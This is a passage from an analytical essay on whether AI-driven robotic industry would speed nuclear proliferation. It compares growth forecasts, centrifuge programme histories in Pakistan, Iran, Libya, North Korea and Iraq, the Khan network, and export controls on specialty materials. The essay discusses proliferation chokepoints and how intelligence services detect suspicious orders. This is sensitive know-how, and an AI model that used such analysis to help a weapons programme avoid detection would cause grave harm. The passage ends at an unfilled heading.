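A different objection is that automation might never be complete. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that the tasks that resist automation, which they call weak links, would restrain growth. If a product needs both machine work and human work, it still needs the human work even when the machine work is almost free.

Binder calculates that even if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short, because the workers freed from the other 19 could all move into the remaining one. Binder expects that someone would probably have automated that task by then.

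Workers displaced by automation could take on the remaining task if most people can learn it, as they might with loading lorries or clearing jams. This is much less plausible if the task is diagnosing a fault in a precision machine, because redundant accountants cannot become expert machinists in a few months. A nuclear programme also needs particular skills in particular places, so an economy could grow twentyfold and still be short of people who can get a centrifuge plant running.

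Economic models do not settle how much the tasks not yet automated would limit growth. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that Jones and Tonetti's model gives explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks, but growth above 30 per cent requires automating 50 to 70 per cent. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would sharply raise the growth rate even if people still did all the research. This supports Binder's claim that an industrial explosion needs no new inventions, but it does not show whether production will be fully automated.

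### The dispute over the pace of adoption

Most economists expect much slower growth. According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), economists in a large survey predicted growth of about 3.5 per cent a year by 2050, even if AI advances extremely rapidly by 2030.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that standard growth theory allows an economy to double every year, and believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They still consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4 to 5 per cent is a more reasonable baseline. Faster growth would require several things at once, including rapid automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on the goods that become automated, and enough buyers to make firms invest. Moll has bet that American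 growth per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Moll and Imas forecast GDP, which values goods at market prices. Binder forecasts physical output and does not convert it to GDP, because prices would fall steeply as machines became abundant. A country could make many times more machinery while its GDP grew much less. Nuclear weapons manufacturing depends on the machinery itself rather than its market value, and a government building for its own purposes would not need customers.

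They also disagree about how AI would spread. Binder thinks AI workers would fit into the economy much as newly arrived skilled workers do, so firms would not have to reorganise around them as they did around cars or trains. Moll and Imas argue that introducing AI is different from adding a million workers to the economy. Binder adds that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years' delay in adopting it is small compared with that uncertainty. Such a delay matters little to whether an industrial explosion eventually happens, but it could matter a great deal to governments trying to prepare for one.

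Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They do not regard such bottlenecks as permanent, and want researchers to ask how institutions could test drugs faster. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. Setting up an unfamiliar factory involves both kinds of task.

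This argument is strong for a whole economy, where millions of firms, regulators and professions have to adapt, but weaker for a single determined organisation. A new company with no existing workforce could design its factories around robots from the start, and a government could exempt a priority project from its own rules. Proliferation depends more on the fastest adopters than on the average one, although even the fastest would need supplies from an economy that might be changing slowly.

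Binder expects regulation to slow automation but not stop it, because any country that allowed robot factories would become much richer and more powerful than those that did not. Roughly annual doubling is possible even under heavy regulation, according to Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder. But competition does not always prevent restraint. Most countries, including many with armed rivals, have stayed out of the nuclear arms race. That precedent is only mildly reassuring, because countries that gave up automated factories would lose ordinary income as well as military power.

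People who study these questions have struggled to persuade one another. In a 2022 forecasting tournament described by Asterisk Magazine, 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2100. The median estimate was 25 per cent among the experts and 5 per cent among the superforecasters. After the groups exchanged arguments, the experts' median was still 25 per cent and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5 per cent.

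Binder's calculation is good evidence that a fully automated economy could grow very quickly. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Grilo, 2026) points out that it is very little evidence of how likely such growth is. Historical data cannot help much, since no economy has ever been able to manufacture its own workers.

### What the averages hide

Even a very detailed input-output table groups millions of products into a few hundred categories, so a narrow bottleneck can go unnoticed within one of them. In the comments on the technical version of Binder's work, a reader suggested that advanced computer chips might hold back the whole expansion, because chipmaking is complex and new capacity takes a long time to build. Binder was sceptical because chips would be a small share of the capital required, but had not investigated in detail and agreed that a larger sector could hide a bottleneck.

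The same problem arises in applying these growth rates to nuclear equipment. The tables are built on the assumption that an economy can make more machinery by adding steel, electronics, energy and labour in fixed proportions. They cannot show whether an automated factory could make one unusually demanding machine or obtain a specialty material that few firms produce. A country could double its output of steel, concrete and electricity several times and still lack that machine or material.

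## How long have countries taken to make their own centrifuges?

Industrial averages don't show how long a country needs to make a particular product, and gas centrifuges are a good example. They are hard to make, yet countries at very different levels of development have made them, and estimates of how long it takes vary widely. By one estimate, countries that developed a centrifuge by themselves needed about two years on average. Iran worked for about 25 years before it started accumulating uranium enriched to 20 per cent.

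If a typical country can develop a centrifuge in two years with ordinary workshops, robotic factories would remove a barrier that is already mostly gone. If it takes decades, the barrier remains, but it may be something other than a lack of equipment.

### From one machine to a working plant

A centrifuge programme first has to get a single machine to separate isotopes. It then has to produce hundreds or thousands of machines that run for long periods without failing. Finally, it has to link them into cascades and keep the plant enriching uranium month after month. Published durations are often measured to different stages, and some include the time taken to finish a bomb.

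American experience shows how far apart these milestones can be. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project gave up on centrifuges because they could not run for long without breaking down, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. In February 1960 Union Carbide, a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission, knew of nobody who had successfully run even two centrifuges linked in a cascade. A Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people then learned to make all the components and ran a cascade at 80 per cent efficiency within 15 months. But its job was to assess how centrifuges would affect proliferation and costs, and it did not build even a pilot plant. In 2012 an American company's plan to install more than 11,000 centrifuges in Ohio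 was in serious technical and financial trouble.

The company in Ohio had to sell fuel at a competitive price, so a government that wanted weapons and cared little about cost would find the task easier than the company did. Even so, the United States was struggling with a large plant half a century after it had mastered a small cascade in 15 months.

The two-year average is the time countries took to reach the first milestone, a completed centrifuge design. Iran's 25 years is the time it took to get a plant producing fairly highly enriched uranium. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) gives averages of seven years for projects begun before 1970 and 17 years for those begun after. Those averages aren't directly comparable with the two-year figure, because they measure the time to a bomb and include countries that used plutonium.

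### Kemp's twenty countries

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) makes the best-known case that centrifuges are already within reach. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and a former adviser to the US State Department, examined 21 centrifuge programmes in 20 countries. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, the research included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and an analysis of what the machine requires. Kemp also used studies that the American and British governments once kept secret.

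Kemp found that technology was a barrier at first, but that this barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The basic centrifuge was designed in the 1960s, when making one took some of the best engineering available. Ordinary industry has since moved well past that level. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries obtained centrifuges with a minimum of skilled people and technical resources, which Kemp thinks many or most developing countries could now match. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counts 13 of the 20 countries as having succeeded without outside help and adds that several of the others could have done so too.

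On this view, export controls cannot prevent a determined state from building centrifuges, so governments should do more to address the reasons states want nuclear weapons. Some feel threatened and others want status. Kemp suggests reducing the threats where possible and strengthening the stigma against nuclear weapons, so that a leader who sought them would be condemned. Many countries with the technical ability, such as Italy and Sweden, did not build weapons. Kemp thinks most such states are content to have the option and value their economic and political ties more than an arsenal.

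Kemp does not propose abolishing controls, which make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges or to use other routes to a bomb. As Jenkins points out, controls can also force a country to develop the technology itself and spend time correcting its own mistakes. But if Kemp is right, a control that delays a program by a few years is useful only if governments use those years to persuade the country not to build a bomb.

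American forecasts from the 1960s partly support this position. Union Carbide estimated how long three kinds of country would need to produce highly enriched uranium with centrifuges, and revised the estimates four years later.

| Kind of country, with examples | 1960 forecast | 1964 forecast | 1964 forecast, with some knowledge of American work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial (Germany, Sweden) | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
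| Intermediate (Israel, Brazil) | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Non-industrial (Cuba, Egypt) | 8 years, with outside help | Could not do it alone | 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

Even in 1960, Union Carbide thought a small secret plant would not be too difficult to build. An Atomic Energy Commission official believed that 20 to 30 countries, besides the leaders, had the necessary skills. Kemp's central point is that many countries now have far better industry than Germany or Sweden had then.

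But these forecasts are much longer than two years because they include building the plant, and most became longer between 1960 and 1964. Union Carbide also expected good information to save an industrial country about three years. Countries that received foreign centrifuge plans often had a very different experience, although the estimate seems reasonable.

### The Khan network

In the mid-1970s, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge plans from a Dutch plant belonging to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He used them in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and built a network of foreign suppliers for it. The network, often described as a shortcut to nuclear weapons, later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

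Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the centrifuge plans Khan took slowed their recipients down. Urenco had already abandoned the design, and the plans were incomplete and partly wrong. They also lacked the designers' tacit knowledge, including the reasons for their choices. Pakistan had started on its own centrifuge, and had to change all its enrichment plans when it switched to Khan's. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan's eventual design took six years to complete, compared with an average of about two for a set of indigenous programmes.

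Iran and Libya received these problems with the used and broken parts they were supplied. Khan later said neither had the infrastructure, trained people or know-how the work required. Iran recognised that the original machine was poor but could not test its first centrifuge based on a new design until 2009.

Buying from a network also made the customers easier to find. The customers used the same parts, so what investigators learned about one programme helped them recognise another. By 2000, American and British intelligence agencies knew that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. In 2003 they arranged for a ship to be intercepted after tracking its cargo from the factory. Montgomery says that knowledge of the machines later helped saboteurs attack Iran's enrichment plant with the Stuxnet computer worm.

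Montgomery calls the net effect a nonproliferation success, which seems too generous. A delay of several years can be valuable, but Pakistan still got nuclear weapons. Jenkins notes that Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges by the time Kemp's article came out, so a bad start did not keep its programme small. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium and did not depend on Khan's centrifuges, but Montgomery accepts that centrifuge technology has since added to its arsenal.

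At a discussion summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2010), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued that supplying enrichment or reprocessing technology, weapon designs or fissile material is a much greater threat than ordinary help with civilian reactors. David Albright, who studies illicit nuclear trade, suggested that networks as extensive as Khan's are rare because they are hard to organise.

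Khan's network sold bad plans and unreliable parts, mostly to countries that were poorly equipped to use them. Its customers' results are much weaker evidence about what a country would do with complete plans, sound components and people who had built the machine before, which is closer to what Union Carbide's forecasts assumed.

### Four national records

Public dates for the four countries are patchy, because all of them worked in secret.

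| Country | Earliest public evidence | First public evidence of a plant | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Khan takes Dutch plans in the mid-1970s | Secret plant at Kahuta set up within a few years | Nuclear-armed |
| Iran | Programme under way by early 1988 | Exposed August 2002; two plants under construction in February 2003 | 20 per cent enrichment after about 25 years; plants bombed in June 2025 |
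| Libya | Shipments known to American and British intelligence by 2000 | None | Gave up in 2003 |
| North Korea | Programme admitted in June 2009 | Plant with about 2,000 centrifuges shown to visitors in November 2010 | Still adding plants in 2026 |

The table contains no date for the first working machine in any of these countries, or for the start of reliable series production.

Iran has the longest record. Wood and colleagues report that its programme had been secret for more than 15 years when Iran confirmed that it was building two plants. Those years included research, purchases abroad and long stretches of little progress, so they don't show how long the engineering takes. The plants worked, but the bombing of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged them, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The missing plant at Isfahan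 may be an exception. The IAEA had planned to inspect it for the first time on the day the bombing began.

Libya is the clearest example of a country that acquired the equipment but never had a working plant. According to Hymans, it bought everything in Khan's catalogue but could not make the pieces work together. When inspectors arrived after Libya gave up the project, much of the equipment was still in its packing crates.

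North Korea is the most worrying of the four, because it is poor, isolated and authoritarian and yet seems to have done well. In November 2010 it invited Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, to see its enrichment plant. He had expected a few dozen centrifuges, according to Arms Control Today's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*. *What I Found in North Korea* (Hecker, 2010) describes 2,000 and an ultramodern control room. Albright and Brannan (2011) judged in *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program* that, if what North Korea told Hecker was true, it had apparently had more success than Iran in less time. Montgomery thinks it started making centrifuge parts itself much sooner than Iran and Libya did.

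North Korea's public dates understate how long its programme took. It first admitted to enrichment in June 2009, declared the experimental phase complete that September and showed Hecker the plant 14 months later. That is too little time to go from nothing to 2,000 machines by any published estimate. The earlier work was hidden, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Hinge Points* says the plant was also built without the world noticing. Hecker's visit showed that the machines were installed, but a single visit cannot show how reliably they ran.

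The timing of North Korea's expansion is much easier to establish, and the expansion has been quick. Satellite images in CSIS's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026) show that workers mostly finished the outside of the Yongbyon plant unveiled in June 2026 within six months of breaking ground. They were still working on the inside ten months later. Photographs from the unveiling indicate that centrifuge cascades were in place on both floors, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). Getting from bare ground to installed centrifuges therefore took about 18 months, roughly two-thirds of it after the outside was built. An annex at another site, Kangson, had apparently started operating in January.

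North Korea then began extending its original enrichment plant in mid-September 2026 and finished the exterior of the extension by late October (ABC News, *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility*, 2026). VERTIC, which specialises in verifying arms agreements, estimates that the country's plants, including the new one at Yongbyon, could together produce about 375 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New enrichment facility in North Korea*, 2026).

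North Korea did all this without robotic factories. Once a country can make reliable centrifuges in quantity and has run one plant, another seems to take a year or two. Reaching that stage takes longer and is the most poorly documented part of the process.

### When a country has the equipment but not the organisation

All seven countries that launched dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970 succeeded. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by 2012, six had failed and Iran's project was undecided. Hymans argues that projects slowed down, even though knowledge and technology had spread, because the later ones were mostly in countries with weak state institutions, where political leaders could interfere with their scientists.

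China built its bomb during a period of poverty and famine, while oil-rich Iraq and Libya spent heavily and failed, so money was not the main difference. Hymans attributes China's success to a party organisation that mostly kept Mao away from the project. According to a review published by the Carnegie Endowment (2013), the project also had a gifted manager, Nie Rongzhen. By contrast, Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, ordered a bomb after India's 1974 test, but the generals did not deliver one.

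Iraq's centrifuge project shows how political interference can ruin the engineering. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked the head of the centrifuge team, Mahdi Obeidi, how long it would take to get the first machine running. Obeidi thought it would take two years, but was afraid to say so and promised one. Kamel gave the team 45 days. They rushed the work, and the machine cracked on its first test run. By 1991 Iraq's nuclear programme had spent ten years and a billion dollars without producing any weapon-grade uranium.

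Obeidi's private estimate matched Kemp's average. That is one engineer's guess, but it suggests that Iraq's centrifuge team did not regard the first machine as unusually difficult. After the war, inspectors found many large, well-equipped nuclear sites. Hymans thinks Iraq could probably have used them to build a bomb within a couple of years if its scientists had not been exhausted, cynical and divided.

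Hymans and Kemp often disagree about how easily nuclear weapons could spread, but both think that a state must know how to run a research and development programme. Kemp names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries whose institutions held them back. Neither thinks that programmes usually fail for lack of machines. They disagree more about how common bad management is. Kemp expects it to stop only a small subset of future programmes, while Hymans thinks it explains the general slowdown since 1970.

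North Korea fits Hymans's argument poorly. He cites its disappointing nuclear tests of 2006 and 2009 as evidence that badly managed states can fail even at supposedly easy steps, but its enrichment programme has since grown into several plants. Hymans was right to distrust American and Israeli forecasts of an Iranian bomb, whose predicted date had moved from 2000 to 2005, 2010 and then 2015. But Iran went on to enrich a large stock of uranium to 60 per cent, so its management problems did not stop its centrifuge programme in the end. The Carnegie review accepts that good management matters, but notes that Hymans's book goes much further by proposing a general theory of what makes weapons projects efficient.

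Iraq and Libya are probably the closest historical parallels to a country that suddenly acquires robotic factories, because both had far more equipment than they could use. The parallel is imperfect. Libya may have wanted its programme mainly as a bargaining chip, and a robotic factory would have AI that could plan and diagnose problems in addition to machines that cut metal. AI engineers would not become exhausted or fear an official like Kamel, but such an official could still order them to finish in 45 days.

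### Which record is the better guide?

Average development times are misleading when they leave out failures. If nine countries develop a centrifuge in two years and a tenth gives up after 15, the average time to success is still two years. Hymans's average of 17 years also leaves out failures, and it covers only three projects. A country considering a programme would want to know the chance of failure as well as how long successful programmes took.

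The two groups of countries also differed before they started. Those that worked alone could partly because they had engineers, suppliers and functioning institutions. Montgomery observes that the states that seek help are often the least able to use it. So we can't blame all of Pakistan's six years on foreign plans, and a weaker country that refused foreign help would not necessarily finish in two years. Pakistan's abandonment of its own design is better evidence that the plans did harm, because it doesn't rely on comparing different countries, but nobody knows how long the abandoned design would have taken.

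*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on illicit procurement, says that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea bought abroad because they could not make centrifuges themselves. Kemp's history suggests that the purchases are weaker evidence of this than they seem. A government in a hurry may buy a machine that its own engineers could have developed, so the record of purchases does not show which countries had no alternative. Montgomery thinks that countries bought partly because it promised to be quicker and partly because they lacked confidence in their own abilities.

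A similar problem affects the slowdown that Hymans describes. After 1970, many of the most capable countries had security guarantees, treaty commitments or no strong wish for a bomb. Montgomery lists Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany among those that explored building one and lacked a clear reason to continue. If capable countries stop trying, the average project can become slower even if the work gets easier. Hymans argues that the NPT cannot explain the slowdown because its controls were weak until the 1990s, but the treaty could have persuaded capable countries not to start even while its controls were weak.

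Secrecy distorts the record in both directions. Some small programmes may have failed without ever becoming known, which would make centrifuges look easier to build than they are. A successful programme may also remain unknown, or become known only when it is nearly finished, as in North Korea. Many programmes also moved slowly because their governments were not in a hurry, or paused when priorities changed, and published histories rarely separate these delays from those caused by technical difficulty.

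Kemp's evidence is convincing for the first milestone, developing a basic centrifuge. So many countries have done this, including some with modest resources, that a competent engineering organisation in a middle-income country probably could too. There is much less evidence about series production, and less still about keeping a plant in steady operation. Union Carbide's forecasts of five to nine years are old and aren't empirical evidence, but they at least estimate the right thing. A present-day state with good institutions might well be faster.

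Robotic factories would mainly help such a state make many reliable machines faster, and it might have managed to make them without that help. They could make more difference to a state like Libya if the AI supplied the engineering organisation that Libya lacked. Kemp's study covered only national programmes, so we can infer little from it about a private firm with no government behind it.

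## Would specialty materials still be hard to obtain?

A state with excellent factories and engineers would still need the materials to make centrifuges. Hecker (2010) toured North Korea's enrichment plant and judged, in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, that the only limit on building more was the country's ability to buy or make many of the specialty materials and equipment. He also said that outsiders knew little about what North Korea could make for itself. The country has since expanded to several plants, so it evidently managed to buy or make what it needed.

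### Why fast machines need strong materials

Each piece of a spinning cylinder would fly off in a straight line if the rest of the wall did not hold it in. The stress on the wall rises with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the stress. Thickening the wall gives limited help because it also adds material that the wall must hold in. The top speed of a flywheel, turbine or centrifuge therefore depends largely on how strong its material is for its weight.

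Faster centrifuges are better at separating isotopes for enrichment. Public control lists and policy papers link high-strength aluminium alloys, certain special steels and carbon fibre to these machines. Manufacturers also use these materials in aircraft, rockets, wind turbines and sports equipment, so governments cannot treat every buyer as a suspect.

### How a material becomes a chokepoint

A material can be a chokepoint only if it has few sellers. NREL, an American national laboratory, reported in 2017 that carbon fibre makers were mostly in the United States, Japan, Europe and China. A few governments can agree on rules for a few producers much more easily than they can watch every workshop that might use the material.

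Those governments can then refuse export licences to buyers they distrust. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls cover one of the special steels. Nelson (2015) points out in *The Truth About 3-D Printing and Nuclear Proliferation* that they also cover the powder form of this steel used in 3D printing.

Orders can also alert intelligence services. In December 2012, authorities in Singapore seized a shipment of high-strength carbon fibre on its way to Iran. King's College London's *Interdicted carbon fibre* (2015) traces the attempted sale through entities in Iran, mainland China, Hong Kong and Georgia. The intended user was still unknown more than two years later, and the seizure did not show whether anyone had planned to build centrifuges with the fibre.

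Refusing to sell a specialty material fails as soon as one producer is willing to sell it. Even then, a government may learn something from the order if somebody notices it and interprets it correctly. Two cases from the early 2000s, both involving aluminium tubes, show how hard the interpretation can be.

### North Korea's tubes

In 2002 North Korea acquired a large quantity of aluminium tubes from Russia. According to Crail's *NK Continues Denial of Enrichment Program*, these became key evidence for the American view that North Korea had a large enrichment programme. In April 2003, after a tip from German intelligence, authorities intercepted more tubes aboard a French freighter in an Egyptian port. DW's *Trial of Nuke Tube Businessman Begins* (2003) reports that the head of the German company that supplied them went on trial that October.

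The evidence began to look weaker over the next few years. Albright (2007), in *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant*, called the American claim a questionable extrapolation from the tubes. In March 2007 an American intelligence official said the agencies still had high confidence that North Korea had pursued enrichment, but only "at least moderate confidence" that it was continuing. North Korea maintained that the tubes had a conventional use and gave the United States a sample to prove it.

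American scientists found traces of enriched uranium on the sample, but Kessler's *Uranium found on North Korean tubes* explains that the tubes might have picked up the traces from equipment that Pakistan had supplied. In 2003 inspectors had found enriched uranium at an Iranian site and eventually traced it to Pakistani equipment. In February 2008 the chief American negotiator, Christopher Hill, told the Senate that the tubes were not for centrifuges, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Hill on NORK Declaration, Disablement* (2008), though he did not rule out that North Korea was enriching uranium. Less than three years later North Korea showed Hecker 2,000 centrifuges.

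Montgomery considers the tube orders a good indicator that could have helped constrain the programme if governments had handled this evidence better. The orders certainly showed that North Korea was interested in enrichment, but they were weaker evidence of how far it had got, as Albright complained. Some of the tubes may also have gone elsewhere.

The United States acted on the suspicion in 2002 by cutting off fuel oil shipments it had been making under an earlier nuclear agreement. North Korea responded by leaving the NPT and resuming plutonium production.

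### Iraq's tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was also trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA concluded that they were most likely for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were better suited to rockets. Everyone agreed that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges, and many analysts treated this as evidence that it was rebuilding its enrichment programme. By October 2002 most agencies were telling policymakers that Iraq was trying to restore its ability to make nuclear weapons.

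In fact Iraq had ended its centrifuge work in 1991, and the tubes were almost certainly for rockets. The presidential WMD Commission reviewed the episode in 2005, and its *Case Study* of Iraq attributes the misjudgement about the country's nuclear programme chiefly to the failure to work out why Iraq wanted the tubes. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 about conventional rockets made from matching tubes, but the CIA dismissed this explanation as a likely cover story. Analysts took both Iraq's denials and its silence as signs of concealment, so hardly any evidence could have changed their minds.

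The CIA's one reasonable argument that the tubes were for a nuclear program was that they seemed too precisely specified for ordinary rockets. After the war, investigators found that the precision came from a badly managed rocket project. Iraq's rockets were inaccurate, and engineers under pressure for quick results had tightened the specifications without finding out why. Some did so to look effective to superiors they feared.

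The IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* correctly concluded before the invasion that the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges. By 7 March 2003, inspectors had made 218 visits to 141 sites, and a team of centrifuge manufacturing experts had examined design documents, purchase records and committee minutes. Inspectors had also investigated Iraqi orders for carbon fibre, another material with a suspicious history in Iraq. The IAEA reported that these orders also seemed unrelated to enrichment, and its inspectors saw such fibre in use in non-nuclear products.

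Iraq still had plenty of high-strength aluminium from the 1980s, but the IAEA judged that the country lacked the equipment and experience to shape it accurately enough. A country with new robotic factories, by contrast, might be able to shape almost anything but lack the right material.

The two orders looked similar from abroad, and the information that distinguished them came mostly from inside the country. Inspectors could visit Iraqi workshops and question the engineers, but nobody could do this in North Korea, so the argument about its tubes went on for years. An unusual order is a good reason to inspect a country, but it reveals much less than an inspection would.

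### An economy with one input missing

Rapid growth multiplies what an economy already makes. Binder's input-output estimate of annual doubling starts from the industries of the American economy. A small country that bought a few thousand robots would start without many of them.

Suppose an economy has ten machine factories, ten power stations and no plant that makes a certain special material. If everything doubles every year, then:

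stock after *n* years = starting stock × 2ⁿ

After ten years of doubling, the country has 10,240 machine factories and 10,240 power stations. It still has no plant for the special material, because it started with none to double. If a product needs all three, the country cannot make it, however large the rest of its industry becomes.

A real economy can build a kind of plant it has never had before. The first producer of each material built its plant using the products of other industries. But growth in existing industries does not automatically create new kinds of plants. The country has to develop or buy specialised equipment, build the plant and learn to produce material of consistent quality.

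Suppose the first plant takes four years to get working, and the country then needs eight times its output. If production doubles every year, that takes three more years, or seven in total. Doubling every six months cuts the total to five and a half years. Faster doubling alone cannot bring the total below four years. A government in a hurry could build eight copies at once as soon as the first plant worked, so the time to the first plant would matter much more than the doubling time after it.

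A large automated economy could shorten that first stage somewhat by building the equipment more quickly and trying several approaches at once. This would help most if the difficulty lay in choosing among the approaches. It would help less if each trial took months to show whether the material was good enough and the next trial depended on the result.

Binder argues that once labour is no longer a constraint, many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base. That may well be true, but a country with plenty of aluminium, iron and carbon may still lack the plant to turn them into a product strong and uniform enough for demanding uses.

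The missing-input argument applies only to countries that start without the material. The United States, Japan and China already have the relevant industries, and an industrial explosion there would multiply them along with everything else. The argument is strongest for small states and private firms, which are also the new producers that would emerge if nuclear weapons manufacturing became widely accessible.

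### China's experience with carbon fibre

China is a useful test case because for years it had a vast manufacturing industry but could not make the best carbon fibre in quantity. Zhang, in *Chinese tech could break barrier to making crucial defence and aerospace material*, attributes this to American and Japanese bans on exporting the production equipment.

Then it developed its own way to mass-produce such fibre. In June 2026 a state-owned group started three more high-performance production lines, which Ma (2026), in *China steps up challenge to US, Japan in a strategic aerospace material*, describes as a challenge to the US and Japanese hold on the high end of the market. The group's chairman said the lines would address a shortage of high-end products and gaps in the range, and help with common difficulties in engineering and mass production, according to Xinhua's *China starts operation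 of three high-performance carbon fiber production lines* (2026). These are company claims relayed by state media, but they suggest that knowing how to make a good material still isn't enough to mass-produce it.

The export bans worked for a long time and then stopped working. They may also have given China a stronger reason to develop its own industry. Montgomery suggests that export controls in general may have this effect, because refusing to sell a technology can signal that it is valuable, whereas selling it can keep the buyer dependent and discourage it from making its own. A government that sells also has some chance of seeing where the goods go. But this works only if the buyer is willing to remain dependent.

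China's experience is an imperfect guide to how long another country would need. China wanted products that could compete with the world's best, in large volumes and at a reasonable price. A weapons programme would need much less material, and cost would matter less. But few countries have anything like China's engineers, suppliers and domestic market, and robotic factories would not supply all of these at once.

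### Civilian demand

The strongest reason to expect the barrier to erode is that demand for these materials for other purposes is so wide. NREL's study forecast rising industrial demand for carbon fibre from aerospace, wind energy, pressure vessels and cars. Composites United, an industry association, reports that world production capacity grew by about 26.5 per cent in its 2025 reporting year, compared with an average of about 6.5 per cent a year since 2017. Capacity would double in 11 years at the older rate and in about three at the newer one. One exceptional year doesn't establish a trend, but this growth happened without an industrial explosion.

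Robotic industry would probably add to the demand for strong, light materials, since an economy building aircraft, vehicles and power plants at great speed would need them. A country might therefore start making these materials for ordinary commercial reasons, and any later weapons programme could then buy them domestically.

So far the increase in volume has been concentrated in China, which was already a producer. Composites United singles out Chinese companies for very large expansions. The America First Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, says that China leads in volume while Japan and the United States still dominate certain kinds of fibre. Carbon fibre could become much more plentiful and still be made in only a few countries. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and export controls could still work despite such growth if the main producers kept cooperating.

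Their cooperation may be harder to keep than it used to be. CKN (2026), a China research network funded by the Dutch government, describes how export controls have grown over the past decade from a specialised tool for arms control and non-proliferation into a way for great powers to protect their economic advantages. A country that fears losing its supply in a trade dispute has good reason to make its own materials, even if it has no interest in nuclear weapons. Aviation Week's *Why Carbon Fiber Is China's Next Big Breakout* takes the speed and scale of China's expansion as a sign of the country's determination to be self-sufficient.

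Greater civilian demand also makes each order less informative. Suppose intelligence services see 20 unusual orders for a material in a year, two of them for centrifuges. If civilian use grows tenfold, they might see 200 orders, with still only two for centrifuges, so the share falls from one in ten to one in a hundred. In Iraq's case, analysts badly misjudged a single order even after studying it for months. Orders can become harder to interpret well before the material becomes easy to buy.

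### Faster materials research

AI might also help a country develop materials it cannot buy. Software could suggest recipes, predict how they would perform and learn from failed batches, while automated laboratories ran tests day and night. Binder's growth estimate assumes no new technology, but Binder expects that assumption to fail within a few doublings, when AI minds would far outnumber human ones. If that happened, today's lists of controlled materials could quickly become outdated.

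Turning a recipe into a working plant takes more time and work. A laboratory can succeed by making one good sample, but a factory has to make the same thing repeatedly, with equipment that drifts and raw materials that vary. AI should help with this too, so the process may become easier than it has been for human engineers. But nobody can collect data from a plant until it exists, so faster research would probably shorten the delay by less than laboratory progress might suggest.

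Kemp thinks material controls were never decisive, because nearly every state could make a basic centrifuge without export-controlled materials. Hecker gave materials much more weight when he assessed whether North Korea could build more plants like the one he had seen, which was far from basic. For a newcomer that wanted many good centrifuges quickly, a missing material would probably still mean a delay of some years, but a robotic economy would have more ways to shorten that delay than today's countries do.

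The warning that governments get from orders for key materials would be harder to replace. Montgomery expects those orders to keep alerting governments unless countries learn to make the materials themselves, which general-purpose industry would help more of them do. North Korean officials told Hecker that they had domestically made all the centrifuge components for the plant that had gone unnoticed until his visit.

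## Can AI and robots replace the know-how of skilled workers?

A country with suitable machines and materials would still need to know how to use them, and some of that knowledge is hard to write down. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb the United States was about to test. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave their work top priority. They still took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

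The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi tell this story in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article. They attribute part of the delay to tacit knowledge, skill learned by practice that written instructions do not fully convey. If AI and robots could acquire such skill, a robotic industry would remove a barrier that better machine tools do not. Otherwise, a newcomer might end up like Libya, which had plenty of equipment but nobody who could make it work.

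### Tacit knowledge

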